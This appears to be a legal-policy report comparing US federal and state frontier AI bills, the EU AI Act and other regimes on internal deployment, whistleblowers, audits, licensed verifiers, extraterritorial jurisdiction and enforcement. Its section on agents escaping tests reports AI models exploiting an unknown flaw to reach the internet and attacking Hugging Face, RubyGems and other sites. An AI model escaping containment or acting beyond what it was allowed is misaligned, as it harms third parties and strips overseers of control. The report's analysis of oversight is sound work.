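Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that the July breach "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A company can use its newest model for months before selling it, often to write code or help build the next model, and a duty that starts at release would not cover any of that use.

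Several FRONTIER Act duties apply before a developer supplies a model to a third party. The framework must cover decisions about internal use, and developers must state in incident reports whether internal use was involved. A large developer must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. California has a similar quarterly duty. The transparency report is required only if the developer supplies the model to a third party, so the public may learn nothing about a model that stays inside the company.

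The EU Act is weaker here because its duties largely depend on placing a model on the Union market. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat some internal use as placing on the market, for example when that use is essential to a service the company sells. They exclude purely internal processes that aren't essential to any product or service and don't affect people's rights in the Union. A research model that runs only on servers in Texas may well fit that description. Article 55 covers risks from developing a model, but this helps most with models the company eventually sells.

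Trahan's rewrite of the federal bill would go further, at least in outline. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people outside management who know that a company has ignored its framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, included whistleblower protection in the title of one of its parts. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists employee protection among the draft's main requirements, but the July bill contains no such protection.

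The bill's confidential channel for incident reports is open to the public, so employees could still use it. However, the Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from other people, and the bill does not stop a company from firing an employee who sends one. Obernolte has a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but Broadband Breakfast notes that it went to a committee in May 2025 and has not had a markup, the session at which members amend and vote on a bill.

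SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. An engineer with other duties who sees the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026, though it is likely to help an employee in Paris much more than one in San Francisco.

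### Annual audits

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require these audits nationally, starting a year after enactment for developers already in the large tier. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit.

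The federal auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to staff, records and systems, subject to the developer's security rules, and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

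A clean audit shows only that a company kept its promises. The auditor may suggest improvements, but only to how the developer ensures compliance. In the pathogen example, an honest auditor would have to report that the developer had followed its framework.

### Licensed verifiers, step by step

For the very largest developers, the FRONTIER Act adds an independent verification organisation (IVO), which has to decide whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The process would work as follows:

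1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary for a licence. Its application sets out its test methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors, and how it will prescribe corrections and keep up with the technology.
2. The Under Secretary checks that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier, at the latest one year after the first licence goes to a verifier with room for a client. A developer that enters the tier later has at least 90 days.
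4. The developer gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier must report any material restriction on its access.
5. The verifier assesses risks from both released and internal models. At least every six months, it sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework and a summary of the main findings, including this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
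7. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must issue an extra report within seven days.
8. If the verifier decides that a model has inadequate safeguards and poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order.

Even if the Under Secretary writes the licensing rules within the 180 days allowed, the first routine report might not arrive until two years after enactment.

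The developer chooses its own verifier, so independence will be hard to maintain. Very few companies are in the top tier, so a verifier that loses one as a client might lose much of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that wanted high ratings also paid for them. The bill leaves the detailed rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

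The main pressure in the other direction is the risk of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to act. This gives verifiers a reason to be thorough, but also to list every conceivable weakness, making the important ones harder to spot. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence.

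A shortage of verifiers is another risk. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary critical of the bill's design, compares it to a bridge inspection system with only three qualified firms and a nine-month wait for every appointment. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because the bill doesn't require a verifier's approval before a release. But the worry is reasonable, because the one-year clock starts for all very large developers once a single verifier has room for just one client. A better clause would start each developer's clock when a verifier is available to that developer. As drafted, the bill provides only for annual reports to Congress on the number of verifiers and their capacity.

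### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophe?

The verifier's benchmark is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Safeguards meet it if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is ten lives a year, or $100 million a year at $10 million a life, which is roughly the order of magnitude that American agencies use. If the model's expected benefits are $5 billion a year, it easily passes a cost-benefit test.

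Now suppose that a $2 million filter would reduce the risk by 90%. It would prevent an average loss of $90 million a year, so leaving it out would be hard to defend. Judge Learned Hand's formula in American negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and would favour the filter. The FRONTIER Act instead compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. The model already passes that test without the filter, and the more useful it is, the more risk its developer can leave in place.

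For larger disasters, the answer depends on differences in probability that no current test can reliably detect. If the possible attack would kill ten million people, a probability of 1 in 10,000 gives an average loss of $10 billion a year, and the same model fails. At 1 in 100,000, the loss is $1 billion and the model passes. The bill also doesn't specify whose forecast of the benefits counts, whether they include the company's profits, or whether benefits to customers can justify risks to people who never use the model. A verifier could give extra weight to the worst disasters, but the definition doesn't require it.

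The test also doesn't bind developers directly. The bill fines a very large developer for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, respond to its report or publish the results, but no clause requires the developer to achieve acceptable mitigation or carry out the verifier's recommendations. The developer could reply that it intends to do very little, receive an opinion that this is inadequate, publish the findings and carry on. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but under this bill the government could restrict the model only once the danger was imminent.

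### Who sets the bar?

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the verification model, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It would therefore rather have licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods than have a statute fix the test. This is a strong argument against detailed technical rules. But competition could lower standards if developers look for the most lenient verifier, and the threat of losing a licence would deter this only if the Under Secretary actually revoked licences.

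The opposite complaint is that companies set their own standards. They choose the thresholds in their frameworks, and Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois legislation before it passed. A duty to follow one's own framework can also discourage ambitious commitments. A company that promises monthly tests and misses one has broken the law, while a competitor that promised tests "where appropriate" probably hasn't.

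Supporters of flexible duties can answer that publication makes vague promises visible, that a company has to explain itself if it weakens them, and that companies know their own models best. These arguments justify letting companies choose their methods, but they are less convincing as reasons to let companies choose how much risk other people should bear. Publicity also does little where a company has few competitors or its customers don't read safety reports.

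Even Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Trahan's revisions of 19 November would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast, although she had not yet published the bill text. That power would make the benefit test close to a binding outcome duty, and its loose wording would matter much more.

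Other Democrats would put the government in charge of the assessment. Amuse on X reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has said that third-party audits alone are not enough. Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would have high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. Either plan would stop developers from choosing their own assessors, but the government would need enough specialists of its own to do the work.

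## When can a country regulate a developer based abroad?

A state can regulate a foreign developer only if it has a genuine link to the developer or its conduct, but no general treaty defines that link. Lawyers therefore rely on a few accepted grounds, most of which come from criminal and competition cases.

### The accepted grounds

Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens inside its borders, including an act that only starts or finishes there. If someone fires a gun across a border and kills a person on the other side, both states may prosecute. France could regulate a training run in a data centre near Paris, whoever owned it, and the sale of an American model to a customer in Lyon.

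A state may also regulate its own nationals abroad, so the United States could apply safety rules to an American developer that trains its models in the Gulf. A company usually has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so a subsidiary incorporated abroad is usually a foreign company even if an American parent owns all of it. In 1982 the United States ordered foreign subsidiaries of American firms to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the United States had no jurisdiction over them, and the order was lifted within months. Counting a foreign affiliate's revenue towards a threshold, as the American frontier laws do, is much less contentious than giving the affiliate orders.

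Under the protective principle, a state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security or basic functions, such as spying or forging its currency. The principle might cover a foreign developer that knowingly helped someone plan an attack on the state's power grid. A general duty to publish safety reports would be hard to justify on this ground, because every state could then regulate every frontier model.

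The remaining ground, harmful effects inside the state, is the most useful for AI and the most disputed.

### How much of the Lotus judgment survives?

In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish people died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law allowed it. The Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

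According to the judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it may apply its laws to people and acts abroad unless some rule forbids it.

Read literally, the permissive half of *Lotus* would let Brazil regulate a Japanese developer that had nothing to do with Brazil, unless international law prohibited it. Few governments argue this way now. States that regulate foreign conduct normally cite a connection to it, and states that object argue that the connection is missing or too weak. The American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law requires a "genuine connection". Turkey had one in *Lotus*, because the court treated the Turkish ship like Turkish territory and so treated the deaths as having happened there. Later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea. The ruling's ban on exercising power abroad has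 lasted much better.

### Effects at home

Competition authorities have relied most on effects, because companies can fix prices from anywhere. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v California* (1993), American states accused reinsurers in London of agreeing to restrict the cover available in the United States. Although British law allowed the agreement, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law, by five votes to four, because the reinsurers had intended and achieved a substantial effect in the United States. The majority saw no true conflict with British law, because it did not require the agreement.

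The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar test in *Intel v Commission* (2017). Intel had paid Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, to delay or cancel laptops with a rival's chips, and argued that these deals had too little to do with Europe. The court held that EU competition law applies to foreign conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union. Probable effects are enough, and the court considered Intel's strategy as a whole rather than each deal separately.

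A developer that sells remote access to millions of Europeans would easily pass this test. But frontier safety laws mostly aim to prevent disasters that are unlikely to happen. If a laboratory in Asia publishes open weights, a terrorist might use them in Europe five years later. That harm would be substantial and perhaps foreseeable, but it is hard to call it immediate or probable. An effects test is therefore a better basis for acting after an incident than for requiring precautions.

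Lawyers also disagree about whether jurisdiction has to be reasonable. The 1987 edition of the American restatement required it to be, and directed courts to weigh the strength of the connection, the importance of the rule and the risk of conflict with other states. Justice Scalia relied on that edition in his dissent in *Hartford*. The 2018 edition treats reasonableness as a way of interpreting American statutes and states that customary international law does not require case-by-case balancing. Reasonableness can still matter a good deal when courts interpret statutes. In *Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court read the antitrust laws narrowly to avoid unreasonable interference with other countries' authority.

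Frontier AI could easily produce the true conflict that was missing in *Hartford*. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, American export-control orders delayed the EU's tests of Anthropic's Mythos model for months. If one government orders a developer to provide access to a model and another orders it to refuse, the developer cannot obey both.

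### A local sale with duties abroad

In *Extraterritoriality and Territorial Extension in EU Law* (2014), Joanne Scott, a professor of EU law, distinguishes extraterritorial laws from those that use "territorial extension". She calls a law extraterritorial if it imposes obligations on people who have no relevant territorial connection with the regulating state. Under territorial extension, a law applies only because of a local connection, such as a sale, but whether the company complies depends partly on what it does abroad. Scott found that the EU rarely passes extraterritorial laws and often uses territorial extension.

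The EU's emissions trading scheme required airlines that used EU airports to hold permits for the whole flight, including any part over the Atlantic. American airlines challenged this, but the Court of Justice upheld the scheme in 2011 because the aircraft were physically present at an EU airport. Other governments still objected. Congress authorised the US government to forbid American airlines to take part, and the EU limited the scheme to flights within Europe. A good legal argument for jurisdiction may not be enough if powerful trading partners reject the rule.

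Under the AI Act, a developer that sells a frontier model in the EU must assess the model's risks and protect its weights, even if the developer's engineers and servers are all in Texas.

Training abroad is harder to regulate where copyright is involved. William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* points to recital 106, under which providers should comply with EU copyright law wherever they train, so that none gains an advantage from weaker rules elsewhere. EU law lets copyright owners opt out of much commercial text and data mining. But copyright is territorial, and recitals help interpret the Act's articles without creating duties. A developer could argue that EU copyright law never applied to copies it made in Texas. The Commission could reply that Article 53 regulates the provider's copyright policy as a condition of selling in the EU, and that American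 law still governs the copying.

A rule that depends on the place of training is easy to avoid. In its British lawsuit against Stability AI, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim that training had infringed copyright, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

### The connecting words in each law

| Law or bill | What connects a foreign developer to it |
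|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models | Placing a model on the Union market |
| EU AI Act, for systems | Selling a system or putting it into service in the Union, or use of its output there |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users |
| FRONTIER Act | "Operating in interstate or foreign commerce" |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | A model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
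| SB 53 | No territorial wording |

The EU's AI Act can cover an AI system used abroad without imposing frontier duties on the developer of the model inside it. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt hires a company in India to rank loan applicants. The company uses an AI system that nobody sells in the EU and sends back the scores. The Act covers that system because its output is used in the Union, and recital 22 describes a similar arrangement. But this output rule, Article 2(1)(c), mentions only systems, so the model's developer has frontier duties only if the model has also reached the Union market.

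A model can reach the EU market in many ways. The European Commission's examples, listed by the law firm Freshfields, include an API, a download, a public repository, a chatbot on a website, an app and a copy on a customer's own servers. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American developers who want to stay outside the EU's AI Act to exclude use in the EU in their contracts. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 4 models withholds rights from people and companies based in the EU, although this doesn't physically stop anyone from copying the files.

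Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds a model into a product for sale in the Union becomes the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded the Union market. This closes a loophole, but the new provider may be a small software firm with no training records and no power to change the original developer's security.

South Korea's AI clause has the broadest wording. The country's competition statute has a similar clause on foreign acts that affect the domestic market. In a 2014 case about an air-cargo cartel, the Korean Supreme Court limited that clause to direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effects. Judges could well read the AI clause the same way. Otherwise a foreign developer could hardly tell in advance whether the law applied, since almost any popular model affects some Korean users.

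The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would apply only if the developer operates in interstate or foreign commerce and a foundation model is "made available or used" in such commerce. The bill doesn't define foreign commerce, which in American constitutional law means trade between the United States and other countries. The bill would therefore cover a Chinese laboratory that sells remote access to Americans, but probably not one with only Chinese customers.

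Even then, some duties might not apply to what the laboratory does in China. American courts presume that a statute covers only domestic conduct unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court said in *Morrison v National Australia Bank* (2010) that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome this presumption. A judge could treat a duty to report on a model's American release as domestic but a duty to protect weights stored in Hangzhou as foreign. Congress could avoid the argument with one sentence applying the duties to any developer that offers a frontier model to people in the United States, wherever it trains or stores the model.

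SB 53 does not state where it applies, so courts would have to set limits on California's territorial reach, based mostly on the US Constitution.

### Models that never leave the company

A San Francisco developer might keep its best model private but let engineers in its Dublin office use it through a coding agent. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether the Act covers such a model and treats the question as open. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

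His main argument takes three steps:

1. The Act covers a provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, and the definition includes supply "for own use in the Union". The Dublin agent seems to fit.
2. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.
3. The frontier duties therefore apply to the model, although the company has never sold it.

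This is plausible, but it depends largely on a recital. The developer would also cite that recital's exclusion for purely internal processes and argue that a research assistant is not essential to any product. That would be harder to argue if the agent writes most of the code for a product the company sells.

If everyone who uses the model is in San Francisco, the connection to Europe is even weaker. Pistillo suggests that the output rule might apply if the company shares the system's research results with staff in Europe. That seems too broad, because sending a single AI-written memo to Dublin could then bring a system under the Act.

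The Act also exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses only for scientific research and development, but it doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which has a special category for small-scale experiments under controlled conditions and treats product development separately. By analogy, a model trained only to study how models deceive people would be exempt, but one that a company uses to build its next commercial model would not. A developer would certainly cite the EU's data protection regulation instead, because its recitals interpret scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work.

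### Agents that escape from a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models, including the company's flagship Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's later technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that existed only inside the company.

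In May, OpenAI's agents had also uploaded hundreds of malicious or spam packages to RubyGems, a library of software for programmers. RubyGems closed registration for four days. OpenAI said the agents had used the site to reach the internet and performed only harmless tasks. Infostart's *Újabb kibertámadásról derült ki, hogy az OpenAI megvadult robotja áll mögötte* (2026) describes a similar attack by OpenAI's systems on DseWiki, a German site. Google and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had got into three companies' systems during tests.

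International law would let Germany respond to an attack on a server in Germany because the damage would occur on its territory, much as the deaths in the *Lotus* case occurred on a Turkish ship. An EU directive on cybercrime already covers attacks on computers in the EU by people outside it, but it requires intent. A developer whose agent escapes by accident probably did not intend to break in anywhere.

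The AI Act itself limits the Commission's authority over models that have not yet reached the market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the clearest on-the-record answer in October. According to The New Indian Express, he said the Act can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An unnamed Commission official gave a slightly different answer in a statement that Punto Informatico published in Italian. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment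 and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

The Commission has also claimed more than either of them. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). If so, the escape would not affect whether the Act applies.

The Commission has some good arguments. Article 55 requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The testing exemption may not matter for Sol, which OpenAI presumably already sold in Europe. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission also treats later training as part of the same model's lifecycle. An unreleased version built from the same pre-training run as a released one might therefore count as the same model.

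Under Article 2(8), the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data about it. This definition fits OpenAI's test badly because, although the agents attacked a working website, OpenAI had intended to keep the test in a closed environment.

The wording of the exemption favours the companies, because it ends when a model is placed on the market or put into service, and breaking into somebody's server is neither. The output rule does little to bring such a hack under the Act, since it covers only systems, not models, and the victim does not "use" the output in any ordinary sense. If EU legislators had wanted a test based on effects, they could have written one, as South Korea did. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares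 that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, go further and say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", The New Indian Express reports.

The unnamed official's version also has a timing problem. A duty to contain a model is useful before the model escapes. If the Act applies only after the escape, the Commission can demand reports and corrections but can hardly fine the company for weak containment before then. EU courts also require a clear legal basis for penalties, so a creative reading of the Act is riskier in a case about fines than in a request for information.

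The Hugging Face attack may not have affected the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company, although it has a Paris office and many European users. The attack on DseWiki has a simpler connection with the EU, but the damage may have been too small to matter.

Reporting duties raise the same uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. The article adds that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future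 ones may not be.

No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Punto Informatico reported in October 2026 that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which are only a preliminary step. A court would probably rule only if the Commission issued a formal decision and one of the companies challenged it.

Under the present text, the Commission's position looks strong for models that a company already sells in the EU and doubtful for models it has never released. An amendment could remove most of this doubt. It could require any developer that sells a frontier model in the EU to contain its unreleased models too, which would be territorial extension in Scott's sense. A separate clause could require any developer to report and correct an escape that causes substantial harm in the EU. A foreign laboratory with no EU business would still have no duty to prevent the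 escape. The EU would struggle to justify such a duty on the basis of effects that had not yet happened, and would probably have to argue that the laboratory threatened the EU's security.

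## How is the law enforced against a foreign developer?

A foreign developer can be fully subject to the EU AI Act even if its staff, servers and most of its money are outside Europe. The Commission cannot search or seize anything there without the other state's consent, so drafters look for something within their own territory that regulators can act on, such as a representative, a bank account or access to customers.

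### A representative inside the territory

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. A developer could give the job to its Irish subsidiary or hire a specialist firm. The representative must:

- verify that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties, including the systemic-risk duties where they apply;
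- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, on a reasoned request;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, including when another company has built it into a product.

The mandate must also let the authorities deal with the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider".

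Verification could be a lot of work. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that it can require access to a wide range of internal documents. For example, a representative in Dublin can hardly confirm that a laboratory in Texas protects its weights without seeing security records. The Act doesn't specify how thoroughly the representative must check.

If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the Commission but leaves it without a local contact when it most needs one. The provider would have to find a replacement, and other firms might not want the job. A better clause would have the outgoing representative keep receiving official letters until a successor starts.

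A general-purpose model's representative probably doesn't risk a fine from the Commission, because the article on fines for these models names only providers. Friedl writes that representatives risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 99, but that article refers to the duties of representatives for high-risk AI systems. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter and allows authorities to hold an online platform's legal representative liable. The same rule for AI would encourage representatives to check more carefully, but they would charge more and might refuse the riskiest developers.

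Foreign open-source developers need a representative in the EU only if their model has systemic risk. If the Commission designates a foreign open-weight model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, there may therefore be nobody in the EU to receive the decision.

South Korea requires a "domestic agent" only from larger foreign companies. A company with no Korean address must appoint one if it meets any of these thresholds in the enforcement decree:

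| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) |
| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) |
| Average daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year | 1 million |

The agent submits the results of the developer's safety measures to the government, and the law treats the agent's violations as the developer's own. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a good agent could easily cost more. The thresholds also work better for companies that sell a service than for those that publish model weights. A laboratory that gives its model away may have little revenue and no way to count its users, so Korea may lack a local contact for the developers whose models are hardest to control.

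### Registering foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to register, wherever they are based. A draft Senate bill, Blackburn's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, contains a subtitle called "Registration of Foreign Artificial Intelligence System Developers", with an enforcement section and a public registry. (Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee.)

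The subtitle is in the part of the bill about liability for harm, so registration could help injured Americans sue. Delivering court papers to a company in China normally requires going through the Chinese authorities under the Hague Service Convention, which can take many months. In *Volkswagenwerk v Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the convention does not apply if the plaintiff can validly serve the foreign company's agent inside the United States.

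A rule that applies to developers because they are foreign is harder to defend against a charge of discrimination than one that applies because they have no local address. The EU rule depends on where the provider is established, so a Chinese-owned provider established in Dublin needs no representative. Blackburn could get most of the practical benefit by requiring any developer without an American address to name an agent.

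### Fines on worldwide turnover

*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The fixed amount can be a larger share of a small company's turnover, such as 30% for a company with a turnover of €50 million.

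To fine a provider, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The same maximum fine applies when a provider ignores a request for information, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a corrective measure. The official text sets no lower maximum for failures to provide information or access, although Lawfare gives one of 1%. A single maximum makes sense because a developer with something serious to hide would otherwise do better to refuse access and pay the smaller fine.

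The FRONTIER Act's penalties accrue daily, which puts more pressure on a company that keeps delaying. How much pressure depends on the daily amount. At an illustrative €1 million a day, the penalties would take 600 days to reach the €600 million in the example above. The EU AI Act mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but the paragraph that grants the power to penalize covers only fines. The phrase may be a leftover from other EU laws, such as the Digital Services Act, which explicitly allows daily payments. If the Commission tried to charge a developer by the day, the developer would have a good argument that the AI Act does not allow it.

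Collecting a fine can be harder than imposing one. National courts in the EU can enforce the Commission's decisions, but courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another government's penalties, so the Commission would need to find money or property in Europe, such as a bank account, shares in a subsidiary or money owed by European customers. Otherwise, the fine may go unpaid. For example, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, more than €90 million in total, apparently without collecting any of it.

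A developer that sells to millions of Europeans is much more exposed to enforcement than Clearview, and it can still be fined for earlier violations after leaving the market. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. Once the decision is final, the Commission has another five years to collect the fine.

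### Testing and removing a model

The Commission can evaluate a model without entering the developer's offices, because the developer can give evaluators in Brussels remote access. The decision that requests access must specify the technical means and the deadline. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators tried. Trade agreements may restrict access to source code, but ordinary remote testing avoids most of that problem. The Commission must still rely on the developer to supply the right model without hidden restrictions.

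If the Commission finds a problem, the European Commission's text of *Article 93* gives it three options. It can request:

1. measures to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and representatives;
2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
3. restriction of the model's availability, withdrawal or recall.

The first option leaves out Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. If a developer protects its weights badly, the Commission can fine it, but apparently has to evaluate the model before requesting better protection. The third option has no such condition, only the general requirement that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request a model's withdrawal with less preparation than it needs to request better protection for its weights.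 A court would probably expect more evidence for a withdrawal, but adding Article 55 to the first option would be a simple correction.

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is useful when a foreign developer has few assets in Europe, because the Commission does not have to enforce commitments that the developer keeps willingly.

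In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests one at first sight. This may be the most useful power against an open-weight release, but its legal basis is debatable. The AI Act authorises the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings, and a developer could argue that a temporary ban goes beyond that. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. This argument does not arise under the Digital Services Act, because the statute itself provides for interim measures.

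### Blocking a foreign service

All the measures in Article 93 are requests to the provider. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it, but the article does not let the Commission order app stores, cloud companies or internet providers to cut off access to the model.

The EU might also be able to restrict access to chatbots and other products. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. EU product-safety law lets market surveillance authorities require that access to a website be restricted as a last resort, so the Commission might be able to block a developer's chatbot. This would not necessarily stop European companies from using the underlying model through an API.

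China's rules are more direct. Article 20 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI covers services supplied from abroad to people in mainland China. If a service breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator must tell the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In a country that already filters foreign websites, that wording clearly allows blocking, although the text doesn't mention it.

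Blocking works even when the developer has no local assets and ignores regulators. It is less effective against people who use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, and it can't remove models that people have already downloaded. It is also easy to abuse. The Chinese measures cover political content as well as safety, and a government could use a vaguely worded power to shut out a foreign service for reasons unrelated to safety. A narrower clause could require a court order, evidence of serious danger and an earlier order that the developer had ignored.

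### The first EU requests

The Commission began with requests for information, which Mätzler dates to 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak. The Commission did not name them at first, but in October dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had confirmed they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

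TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as saying that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, but that figure is probably the total for both groups.

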